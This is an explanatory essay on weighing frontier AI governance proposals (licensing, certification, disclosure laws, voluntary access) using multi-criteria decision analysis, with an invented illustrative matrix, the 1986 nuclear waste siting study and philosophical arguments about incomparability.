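# How to compare AI governance proposals across incommensurable criteria

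## The proposals, the criteria and a worked example

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies build and release AI systems. Much of the present debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One proposal for governing it might reduce the chance of a catastrophe but keep useful systems from the public for months. Another might reduce that chance less but give journalists, researchers and voters a much better view of what the companies are doing. Lower risk, faster access and public scrutiny have no common unit, so a legislator cannot choose between the proposals through better measurement alone.

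Officials who choose sites for power stations or decide which medicines a health service will pay for have the same problem, and much of the thinking about it comes from environmental and health policy. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once, developed within operations research from the early 1960s. People who work on such choices still disagree about how far a method should go towards choosing the best option.

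### What the companies ask for

In the United States the choice is still open. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported at the end of November that federal legislation had largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. In September President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to the firms to press ahead and police themselves. Three states have already passed disclosure laws. According to Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, California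 set the core requirements, New York showed that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification of key disclosures.

The large developers have published their own plans. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the policy statements of five of them in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found that the most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development.

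Anthropic wants a government agency that can keep a dangerous model off the market. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would cover developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results and hire an independent evaluator.

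The agency could step in if a developer skipped any of this, if the evaluator lacked independence or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. But Anthropic presents all of this as a set of options, along with optional safeguards. One safeguard would make the agency go to court for every remedy, and another would forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk. An "agency able to block releases" could therefore be quite strong or fairly weak.

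Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more. In June he proposed that AI systems, like aeroplanes, should have to pass technical tests, with the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower gains in capability, starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation and lists five principles, including speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors.

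In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asks Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing federal office, to evaluate the most capable models. It also wants a comprehensive federal framework, once in place, to override state laws on the same risks. Pielemeier and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. This omission matters a lot when comparing plans, because giving CAISI that power would make this a different proposal.

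Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) under federal supervision. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check compliance once a year and report confidentially to the FARO. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary, although Google says tougher audits could become compulsory once technical standards exist.

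In July, Demis Hassabis, head of the company's Google DeepMind laboratory, went somewhat further. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, he proposed that companies submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. This would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States.

Microsoft's plan is the oldest of the five, since the blueprint that Pielemeier and colleagues cite for it dates from 2023. Microsoft asked for a new regulator to license the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them. It also wanted "safety brakes" so that the operators of critical infrastructure could disengage a system that misbehaved. The field has changed a lot in the three years since, and the company may not want all of that today.

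Meta rejects review before release. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power. He wants to put superintelligence in everyone's hands because he thinks concentrated control is the greater danger. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he would have laboratories share partly trained models with the government during training and provide engineers to find and patch security problems. The public release would still go ahead on time. Meta's own independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

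### Why the criteria conflict

Testing takes time, and a regulator that can block releases will sometimes do so. A plan that does more about catastrophic risk will therefore tend to delay releases, and delay can do harm. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. He still thinks an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on making AI systems safe, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Zuckerberg wrote, in a passage quoted by Axios, that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models race ahead. So the two men disagree about the factual question of how delay affects risk, and also about how much delay is worth accepting.

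Openness conflicts with safety because a body that tests models for dangerous abilities will accumulate dangerous findings. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such a body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage, and that the public would not trust it if it examined only what companies and security agencies fear. Secrecy would help protect the findings from spies but worsen the distrust. Google would keep final audit reports confidential, partly to prevent misuse of security findings and partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic would have evaluators publish their reviews but let developers redact trade secrets and anything that would materially compromise security.

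More criteria could be added. Industry funding, for example, can pay for scarce expertise, but it resembles the way banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI governance and found quite different priorities. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed one letter wanted the US government to help gain time. The 84 signatories of another, mostly from outside the rich countries, gave priority to human rights. Risk, delay and openness are enough to show the difficulty, but a real comparison would need a longer list of criteria and reasons for including each one.

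Even with only three criteria, there is no common unit. Delay is measured in months, catastrophic risk in the probability and severity of harm, and openness has no natural unit. To trade one against another, somebody has to decide how many months of delay a given cut in risk is worth, and no experiment can settle that. Anthropic comes close to admitting this about its own menu. It notes that policymakers can mix the remedies and safeguards to strike different trade-offs between poorly safeguarded models and overbroad regulation, and it leaves the choice of trade-off to them.

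### The illustrative matrix

A small example makes the problem easier to handle. It has four options:

- **L**: a licensing agency that can block releases
- **C**: certification by an industry-funded, government-supervised body
- **D**: a law that requires disclosure, audits and incident reports
- **V**: voluntary access for the government before release

| Option | Risk reduction (points out of 100; higher is better) | Release delay (months; lower is better) | Openness to public scrutiny (out of 10; higher is better) |
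|---|---|---|---|
| L | 80 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 30 | 1 | 8 |
| V | 10 | 0 | 2 |

All twelve numbers are invented, not estimated, and none is a rating of a company's plan. The companies' plans also don't match the rows, because Anthropic wants disclosure and audits as well as a power to block, and OpenAI supports the state disclosure laws as well as federal testing. The first comparisons use only L, C and D. V is added once a fourth option makes a difference.

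Each row of the example table is an *option*, one of the proposals under comparison. Each column is a *criterion*, a respect in which options are better or worse. The whole table is a *performance matrix*, which lists how each option does on each criterion. A *score* is an option's performance on one criterion, converted to a stated scale, such as the 50 for C on risk reduction. A *weight* is the number that sets how much a criterion's score counts in the total. The table contains no weights, and nobody can work them out from the scores. They have to come from a person or group with a view about what matters.

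People can disagree about scores too. Someone who shares Zuckerberg's view of delay would object to the 80 for L before any discussion of weights, because they would expect losing six months to make the world more dangerous.

### What the numbers can bear

Before using any weights, an analyst can look for *dominated* options, which are no better than some other option on any criterion and worse on at least one. Suppose someone proposed another certification scheme with 45 points of risk reduction, a three-month delay and an openness score of 5. C reduces risk more, causes less delay and has the same openness score, so the new scheme is dominated. If only these three criteria matter, there is no reason to choose it over C.

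Dominance eliminates none of the options in the matrix, because each option beats every other on at least one criterion. L reduces risk most, followed by C and then D, but that order is reversed on delay and openness. V has the shortest delay, though it ranks last on the other two criteria.

Checking for dominance requires knowing only which of two scores is better, so an *ordinal* scale, which gives just their order, is enough. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the runner in second place lost by a stride or by a minute. On an *interval* scale, the differences between scores are also meaningful. A rise of ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming whether it starts from 5 degrees or from 20.

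The distinction matters once anyone does arithmetic with the scores. L, C and D score 3, 5 and 8 on openness, so the step from C to D (3 points) looks larger than the step from L to C (2 points). If the scale is only ordinal, though, scores of 3, 7 and 8 would describe the options equally well, because the order is the same. The steps would then be 1 and 4 points, and the step from L to C would look larger, so comparing the sizes of steps on an ordinal scale is meaningless.

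With an interval scale it does. The only changes allowed are those that multiply every score by the same positive number and add the same constant. Multiply by 10 and add 20, and the scores become 50, 70 and 100. The steps are now 20 and 30, still in the ratio of 2 to 3. The scores themselves do not keep their ratios, however. D's score was more than two and a half times L's and is now exactly twice it, so on an interval scale it makes no sense to call D "twice as open" as L. Months are better behaved in this respect, since zero months really is no delay, and six months is three times two. (Whether the sixth month of delay does as much harm as the first is another matter.)

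The example assumes that risk reduction and openness are interval scales. For real proposals, an analyst would have to defend that assumption, particularly for openness. The analyst could define 0 as total secrecy and 10 as full publication and still have no good reason to think that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

Criteria are *incommensurable* if they lack a common unit, as months and openness points do. Options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Options can be comparable even when the criteria are incommensurable. For example, C is better than the clumsy certification scheme, and we can see that without converting months into openness points. L and D are harder to compare because L does better on risk and D does better on everything else. It is not obvious whether one of them is better overall, whether they are equally good,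 or whether they are incomparable.

There are four main views about what to do at this point. The first is to put all the criteria on a single scale, give each a weight and add up the results. The second is to compare the options but accept that some pairs may stay unranked. The third is to use the criteria to structure deliberation, so that people argue over the matrix and then make the judgement themselves. The fourth is to replace weights with priorities and limits, for instance by rejecting every option that falls short of a minimum standard on catastrophic risk before considering anything else.

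## First view: put all criteria on one scale and add them up

Decision analysts, who advise people on hard choices, begin their case for adding up the criteria by pointing out that somebody will choose anyway. A legislator who votes for the licensing agency (L) over the disclosure law (D) accepts five more months of delay and five fewer points of openness in return for 50 points of risk reduction, though she may never have thought of it as an exchange. If she votes the other way on a very similar bill next year, she has probably contradicted herself, but nobody can point this out because she never wrote down what she thought a month of delay was worth.

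Seth Binder and Stephen Polasky made the same point about environmental policy in *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), writing that whoever decides has to compare apples and oranges, "either explicitly or implicitly". Decision analysts prefer to do it explicitly. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), Keeney pointed out that once the dominated options are gone, any further gain on one objective can mean a loss on another, and the consequences are usually uncertain as well. He thought it very difficult to handle all this logically and consistently in one's head. His textbook with Howard Raiffa, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), sets out how to do it on paper.

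Writing the trade-offs down also separates questions of fact from questions of value. An engineer may be able to estimate how long a licence would take, but she has no special authority on how much a month's delay matters. Critics can then accept one judgement and dispute the other.

The people whose preferences go into such an analysis need no mathematics. For his doctorate, Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training. If she ordered too little, doctors would ask for blood the hospital did not have, and if she ordered too much, some would pass its legal limit of 21 days. Keeney used her answers to build a function of the amounts short and expired, which he judged a reasonably good representation of her preferences. He also describes a study of twenty US Air Force pilots, in which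 researchers modelled how safe each pilot thought a landing was, given the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the remaining fuel. They compared the model's ranking with the pilot's own choices between forty pairs of landings and found the match satisfactory. So a formula can capture what people prefer, at least when they know the subject well, though it doesn't show whether they ought to prefer it.

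### The additive model

The standard formula is a weighted sum:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here *a* is an option and V(a) is its total. Each v is a *value function*, which converts a raw score such as "two months" into a number for how good it is, usually from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each w is the weight of a criterion, and the weights add up to 1.

The simplest value function is a straight line. Risk reduction ranges from 30 to 80 points across L, C and D, so 30 becomes 0, 80 becomes 1, and C's 50 points, two-fifths of the way between them, become 0.4. Fewer months of delay are better, so six months become 0, one month becomes 1, and C's two months become 0.8. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for risk reduction, 0.3 for delay and 0.2 for openness.

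| Option | Risk reduction (weight 0.5) | Release delay (weight 0.3) | Openness (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

C's total is 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.52, so the certification scheme wins narrowly, and the other two tie.

A straight line treats every month of delay as equally bad, and the person whose values are being measured may disagree. An analyst can check by asking her for the midpoint, which is the delay where shortening from six months to that point is worth as much to her as shortening from that point to one month. On a straight line, the midpoint is three and a half months. Someone who thinks the early months cause most of the harm might say two and a half. That delay then gets a value of 0.5, and further questions of the same kind fill in the rest of the curve. With straight lines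 between the three known points, C's two months are now worth 0.67 instead of 0.8. With the weights unchanged, C's total drops to 0.48 and it moves from first place to last.

The Department of Energy's *Overview of the Decision-Aiding Methodology*, a lay reader's guide to the nuclear waste study described below, gives an example of a curve that bends the other way. A site that scores only 5 out of 10 on environmental impact might deserve 80 out of 100 for desirability if it mostly meets the objective and further improvement would add little. For cost, the guide uses a straight line.

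### Where the weights come from

It is tempting to read the weight of 0.5 as a statement that risk is the most important thing in AI governance. In this model it means something narrower. A *swing weight* expresses how much the move from the worst to the best score on a criterion matters, over the range in the matrix. The analyst can get it from the legislator in four steps:

1. She imagines a proposal with the worst score on everything: 30 points of risk reduction, six months of delay and an openness score of 3.
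2. She may move one criterion from worst to best. She picks risk, from 30 points to 80, and the analyst gives that swing 100.
3. She rates the other swings against it. Cutting the delay from six months to one seems to her 60 per cent as valuable, and raising openness from 3 to 8 seems 40 per cent as valuable. These swings get 60 and 40.
4. The analyst divides each number by their sum, 200, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

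The answers can be checked against each other. Since 60 and 40 make 100, the legislator ought to be indifferent between the risk swing alone and the other two together. This is in fact the choice between L and D, and it is why they tie. If she finds that she would much rather have L, one of her earlier answers was wrong and she should revise it. (People do make systematic errors with questions like these.)

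The Department of Energy's guide says a weight should not express "some ill-defined generic importance" of an objective. If every proposal caused a delay of between one month and six weeks, even someone who hated delay should give it a small weight, because the proposals would differ by only about two weeks at most. Adding V to the matrix widens all three ranges, so the legislator has to set the weights again. Keeping the old ones could reverse the order of two options.

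Weights also imply exchange rates between criteria. The 50 points between the worst and best risk scores are worth 0.5, so each point is worth 0.01. A five-month difference in delay is worth 0.3, or 0.06 a month, and a five-point difference in openness is worth 0.2, or 0.04 a point. Anyone who accepts these weights therefore accepts that a month of delay is as bad as losing 6 points of risk reduction, and that a point of openness is worth 4 points of risk reduction.

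Put this way, the result is much easier to argue about. Choosing C over L gives up 30 points of risk reduction but saves four months, worth 24 points, and gains two points of openness, worth 8, for a total gain of 32. Choosing C over D gains 20 points of risk reduction but gives up a month and three points of openness, together worth 18. C wins both comparisons by 2 points, a margin far too small to trust if the scores were real estimates.

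A *sensitivity analysis* recomputes a result with different inputs to see whether it holds. If a point of openness stays at 4, C comes first as long as a month is worth between 5.5 and 8 points of risk reduction. Below 5.5 the licensing agency comes first, and above 8 the disclosure law does. The legislator only needs to know which of these three ranges the value of a month falls in, not the exact value. Amodei and Zuckerberg would presumably choose different ranges.

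### When it makes sense to add

The weighted sum depends on *preferential independence*. Keeney defines two criteria as preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between combinations of those two stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. In the example, the number of months the legislator would accept for a given cut in risk must not depend on how open the scheme is.

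That could easily fail. She might tolerate a six-month wait from an agency that publishes its reasons, but only a two-month wait from one that works in secret, because she couldn't tell whether the secretive agency was using the time well. No fixed exchange rate between months and risk points would then describe her values, so the weighted sum would misrepresent them. The analyst can sometimes fix this by redefining the criteria, for instance by scoring unjustified delay instead of total delay if that is her real worry.

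Another remedy is a formula that lets the criteria interact. Keeney gives a multiplicative form, which for two criteria comes to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂u₁u₂

The last term raises or lowers the score of an option that does well on both criteria. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, an option that is perfect on one criterion and worst on the other scores 0.3. An option that is perfect on both must score 1, so the last term adds the remaining 0.4. This would suit someone who thinks that audits and publication achieve little separately but a lot together. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term is zero and the formula is additive again.

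A *utility function*, written u, resembles a value function but also reflects a person's attitude to gambles, so an analyst can use it when outcomes are uncertain. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected utility. Under the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s, a person should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Since catastrophic risk is a matter of probabilities, a serious version of the example would need this step too. It would also need stronger independence conditions that cover preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes.

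### Using money as the scale

Cost-benefit analysis is the best-known way to put everything on one scale. The analyst expresses each effect in money, subtracts the costs from the benefits and recommends the option with the largest net benefit. The arithmetic can be the same as in the weighted sum. If a point of risk reduction were worth $1 billion, a month $6 billion and a point of openness $4 billion, then L, C and D would be worth $50 billion, $52 billion and $50 billion more than the imaginary proposal with the worst score on everything. These are the earlier totals multiplied by $100 billion.

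In a multi-criteria analysis, a fairly small group usually sets the exchange rates by reflection, discussion or negotiation. An economist instead tries to infer them from what everyone affected would be willing to pay. She can use market prices where they exist. Otherwise, she may look at how much more people pay for houses near a clean lake, or ask people in a survey whether they would pay a given sum for, say, 10 per cent more humpback whales.

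Money has advantages as a common scale. It is familiar, it allows comparison between very different policies, and in principle it covers the whole public, not only the people involved in the decision. In the Issues in Science and Technology article, Binder and Polasky cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that the benefits of the 1990 Clean Air Act would be about thirty times its costs. The estimate is useful even to someone who disputes its details, because the law would still be worth having if the ratio were ten times too high.

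But willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so the method gives richer people more influence unless the analyst counts a poor person's dollar more heavily. Some effects are also hard to price. Binder and Polasky mention species with spiritual or cultural value, and openness to public scrutiny seems similar. The probabilities of catastrophes are hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, and a small change in the assumed probability can change the advice a lot. An economist trying to price L's advantage over C would immediately face this problem.

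Governments that require cost-benefit analysis have had to allow for such effects. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 directed US agencies to prefer the approaches that maximise net benefits, but its definition of benefits included qualitative ones that are hard to quantify and still essential to consider. This leaves officials with a sum of money, a written description, and no rule for combining them. Binder and Polasky would often report several results instead of one, including physical measures where nobody can estimate a reliable price, and would show how the ranking changes with the disputed assumptions. They regard cost-benefit analysis as one of many multi-criteria methods because, like the others, it needs relative values from somewhere.

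### Five sites for nuclear waste

In 1986 the US Department of Energy used a weighted sum to help decide which sites to investigate for a permanent nuclear waste repository. A 1982 law required the Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for "characterization", which meant sinking shafts to the depth of the planned repository and testing the rock. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) puts the cost of characterization at up to $1 billion per site.

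The department had already compared the five sites in draft assessments of December 1984, using three simple methods to combine rankings of the sites. It received more than 20,000 comments on the drafts, and the National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management called the comparison "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased". The department then started again with a full multiattribute utility analysis and asked the same Board to review it. The Department of Energy (1986) published the analysis in May as *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization*.

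The analysts divided the objectives into two periods. For the period after closure, they considered how much radioactive material would escape over 100,000 years. A panel listed scenarios, such as someone drilling near the repository or a large fault moving through it, and estimated the probability of each at each site and the releases that would follow. On the utility scale, 0 meant a site that only just met the federal limits and 100 meant the lowest possible releases. All five sites scored above 99.

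Fourteen objectives covered the roughly eighty years before closure. Eight concerned deaths, separated by whether the victims were workers or the public, whether radiation was the cause, and whether the deaths came from the repository or from transporting the waste. Three concerned the environment, one concerned the disruption of local communities, and two concerned the costs of building and transport. Deaths and costs have natural units. The panels built their own scales for the rest, such as one for aesthetic damage that ran from 0 (none) to 6 (three major effects, for example on a national park).

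Six panels of technical specialists estimated how each site would perform. Four senior managers at the department supplied the value judgements in structured interviews with decision analysts. The department kept the groups apart, so the managers did not know the formal estimates for the sites and the specialists did not know the managers' trade-offs. This made it harder for anyone to adjust the inputs to favour a particular site.

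The managers expressed their trade-offs in dollars. They valued preventing one death at $1 million for a worker and $4 million for a member of the public. They valued avoiding the worst level of disruption to local communities at $500 million, which the department explained as $10,000 for each of 50,000 residents. Avoiding the worst aesthetic damage was worth $100 million to them, the worst biological damage $30 million and the worst archaeological damage $20 million. Cost-benefit analysis uses the same units, but these values came from the four managers rather than from measuring what the public would pay.

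From there the calculation was simple. The specialists expected 5.3 members of the public to die in accidents during transport to Richton Dome, for example, which added $21.2 million to that site's total. The department's results for the period before closure, in millions of dollars or their equivalent, were as follows (lower is better):

| Site | Rock | All harms except cost | Cost | Total | Rank | Chosen? |
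|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 154 | 8,900 | 9,054 | 1 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 203 | 9,970 | 10,173 | 2 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 193 | 10,620 | 10,813 | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 300 | 11,640 | 11,940 | 4 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 142 | 14,350 | 14,492 | 5 | Yes |

Cost decided the ranking because the sites differed by more than $5 billion on cost and by at most $158 million on all other criteria together. Hanford had the lowest combined non-cost harms but ranked last overall. The department explained that earlier rounds of screening had removed sites likely to do badly on health, safety or the environment, but not sites likely to be expensive.

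The analysts then tested whether the ranking would change under different values. They multiplied the value of preventing a death by 25, and the order stayed the same. They also tried every possible weighting of the periods before and after closure. Hanford came last at every weighting, and the rest of the order in the table held until the period after closure had more than 99 per cent of the weight. According to the department, going beyond that point would mean accepting more than 350 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards.

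That result looks extremely robust because the sites were about 27 points apart on the utility scales before closure and less than a quarter of a point apart after it, so the weight on the later period had little effect on the ranking. The result was more fragile under pessimistic assumptions about what might happen after closure. Yucca Mountain then lost first place once the later period had about 20 per cent of the weight, and dropped out of the top three at about 35 per cent.

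Leaving out cost also changed the result, even though the department's own siting guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations before closure. The top three sites were then Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, as long as the later period had less than about 57 per cent of the weight. The managers had tried to respect the guidelines by giving cost somewhat less weight than they otherwise would have, but the sites differed so much in cost that it dominated anyway.

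In April 1986 the Academy's Board praised the quality of the work and saw no sign of bias, though it had reviewed the analysis of the period before closure for only one site and had chosen not to see the final rankings. It was disappointed that the department had twice ignored its advice to bring independent experts into the scoring. It also suggested that the managers could have drawn on value judgements from outside the department. From the one site it had seen, the Board predicted that cost would largely determine the ranking. It took this as confirmation that the method was useful mainly to "illuminate the factors involved in a decision", and should not be used to make the decision itself.

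### Three good sites or a good set of three

On 28 May 1986 the Secretary of Energy announced that the department would characterise Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, which had ranked first, third and fifth. The Radioactive Exchange, a trade newsletter, reported in *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) that these were the same three sites the department had picked in its heavily criticised 1984 drafts.

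Reporters asked how the department could justify choosing the site that ranked last. The department replied that Hanford was still expected to perform more than a hundred times better than the federal release standards required, so its last place for performance after closure made little practical difference. It said Hanford ranked last for the period before closure because of cost, which ranked below other considerations under the guidelines, and that Hanford added a third type of rock to the selection.

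The last of these reasons applies whenever several options are chosen together. The department compared its task to choosing a portfolio of investments, where the three best individual choices need not make the best set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site has a 30 per cent chance of proving unusable. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 per cent. If two of the sites are in salt and would share any fatal flaw, the chance rises to 9 per cent. The three top-ranked sites included two in salt, so replacing one of those two with a weaker site in different rock could make the whole programme safer. The same could be true of AI governance, since a legislature can pass more than one of the options in the matrix, and two that fail for the same reasons give little protection against each other's failure.

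The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the choice. Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Hanford would also have provided three types of rock, and Richton Dome had ranked above Deaf Smith, though Deaf Smith was slightly better once cost was left out. More seriously, the analysis could not show whether diversity justified choosing lower-ranked sites, because the department had scored the sites one at a time. It had considered a portfolio analysis, which would have scored every set of three, but decided against it because it would have been longer and more difficult. As a result, the managers had put an explicit figure on damage to archaeological sites but none on diversity, which helped to lift Hanford from fifth place into the final three.

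Officials in the affected states concluded that the analysis had been for show. Terry Husseman, who directed Washington State's nuclear waste programmes, told the newsletter that the department had developed a methodology, brought in outside experts to review it and then just ignored it. His state prepared to sue, arguing that the choice of Hanford was arbitrary. Nevada had filed five suits on the day of the announcement, and Texas sued a day later.

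Other critics doubted the ranking itself. Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, repeated the study's analysis of the period before closure. They kept the department's site scores but took the value judgments from fifteen students at a college in Washington State instead of the department's managers. Richton Dome now came first, followed by Deaf Smith, Yucca Mountain, Hanford and Davis Canyon. Cost no longer dominated, and some students could not imagine a maximum that would be too much to pay. Weiner and Quiggle concluded that the results depend strongly on who supplies the values, and that a public decision needs a representative group of the people it affects.

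This was a small study, with only three students drawing each utility function, and students are not representative of the public. Still, the results are awkward for the department in a way the study did not stress. The students and managers had very different views about money, but both groups' top three sites were Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith, in a different order. On the scores alone, neither group would have chosen to dig at Hanford.

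The analysts reply that they never meant the ranking to settle the matter. Merkhofer and Keeney described the study as an aid to the department's selection, and said it had clarified the sites' advantages and disadvantages and the uncertainties about how a repository would perform. The department had said from the start that it would not base its decision solely on the results. This defense has some merit. Husseman could say exactly how the final choice departed from the analysis, and Weiner and Quiggle could substitute other people's values for the managers', only because the department had published both. But if the analysis leaves out a consideration important enough to overturn its ranking, the public can't check how the decision-makers weighed that consideration.

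Congress, rather than the courts, settled the choice among the three sites in 1987, when it amended the law so that the department would characterise only Yucca Mountain. Weiner and Quiggle noted that no methodical analysis had supported that decision, which Congress had apparently made on a single criterion, political feasibility.

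## Second view: compare options without forcing a full ranking

A weighted sum gives every option a total, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. Some economists and philosophers object that a careful person can rank some pairs of options and still have good reason to leave others unranked.

### Neurath's two factories

Otto Neurath, a philosopher who helped found the Vienna Circle, gave an early example in 1919 in his work on how a socialist economy could plan without market prices. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) retells it. Two factories make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons.

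In a market, wages and the price of coal determine which of two factories is cheaper. A planner without prices has to decide whether saving 60 tons of coal is worth the labour of 100 more people. Neurath thought this depended partly on whether engineers would find better ways to use water power and solar heat, and on whether the planner feared that later generations would freeze because an earlier one had burned too much coal. He saw no way to measure both options in a single unit. Martinez-Alier and colleagues add that a planner today would also have to consider carbon dioxide.

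The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek concluded from the same difficulty that a planned economy could not be rational. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Fred Taylor defended socialism against them by proposing that a planning board could set prices by trial and error. But Lange and Taylor accepted Mises's assumption that rational choice needs a common unit, an assumption Neurath had rejected.

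A decision analyst could agree with most of what Neurath said about coal. The analyst would add that a planner who picks the second factory has shown that she values 60 tons of coal at least as much as the labour of 100 people. Neurath's point was that the planner had no such figure to look up before she chose.

### Better what?

Neurath rejected what Martinez-Alier and colleagues call *strong comparability*, the assumption that a single comparative term, such as "better overall", can rank all the options. *Weak comparability* holds that some value conflicts are irreducible, but that people can still use practical judgement to choose rationally between the options.

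Their defence of weak comparability starts from a point about grammar that the philosopher Peter Geach made in 1956. A red book is both red and a book, but a big flea is big only for a flea and isn't a big animal. Geach thought that "good" works like "big". *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy* (Munda 2013) quotes a passage in which he says that a good tennis stroke is a human act but not necessarily a good human act. So when someone says that one thing is better than another, we should ask "better what?" The licensing agency (L) may be a better safeguard against catastrophe than the disclosure law (D), and D may be a better source of information for voters, but we can't tell from either fact which is better overall.

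But the legislator can answer Geach's question by saying that she wants to know which would be the better law for governing frontier AI. The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that every comparison needs a stated respect, but she thinks this may be just a list of everything relevant. "Goodness as a career", she writes in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), could just mean salary, interesting work, time for family and so on, and a particular career as a janitor might still be worse in that respect than one as a philosopher. So the legislator has to say what she is comparing, but Geach's point doesn't show that the comparison will fail.

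Options can be comparable without a common unit, so the lack of one doesn't show that some pairs of options have no ranking. The economist Amartya Sen calls the lack of a common unit a "much over-hyped" problem in *Reason and Justice* (2016). Anyone who thinks that some pairs have no ranking needs a further argument.

### The small-improvement argument

Two proposals can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose the legislator has studied L and D and thinks that neither is better. The sponsors of L then cut its delay by a week. The new version, L+, is better than L because it is the same except for the shorter wait. If L and D had been equally good, L+ would also be better than D. But after thinking about it again, the legislator still thinks that neither L+ nor D is better, so L and D were not equally good.

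Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, later Keeney's co-author.

If the argument is right, the weighted sum can't describe the legislator's values. L and D tied at 0.50, and a month of delay was worth 0.06, so cutting a week from L's delay raises its score to about 0.51 and puts it ahead of D. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because any formula that gives each option a single number will break a tie as soon as one option improves.

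Philosophers disagree about why the legislator is undecided. One of the bills may be better, or they may be exactly equal, and she just can't tell. With real AI legislation, ignorance must be a large part of the problem, since nobody knows how much a licensing agency would reduce risk. Chang replies with cases in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. Someone might taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. Similarly, the legislator could accept all twelve scores in the matrix and still be undecided, although she might not know how much a month of delay ought to matter.

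Raz thinks such options are incomparable. On his account, it is false that L is better than D, false that it is worse, and false that they are equally good. In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) describes this account as the standard one.

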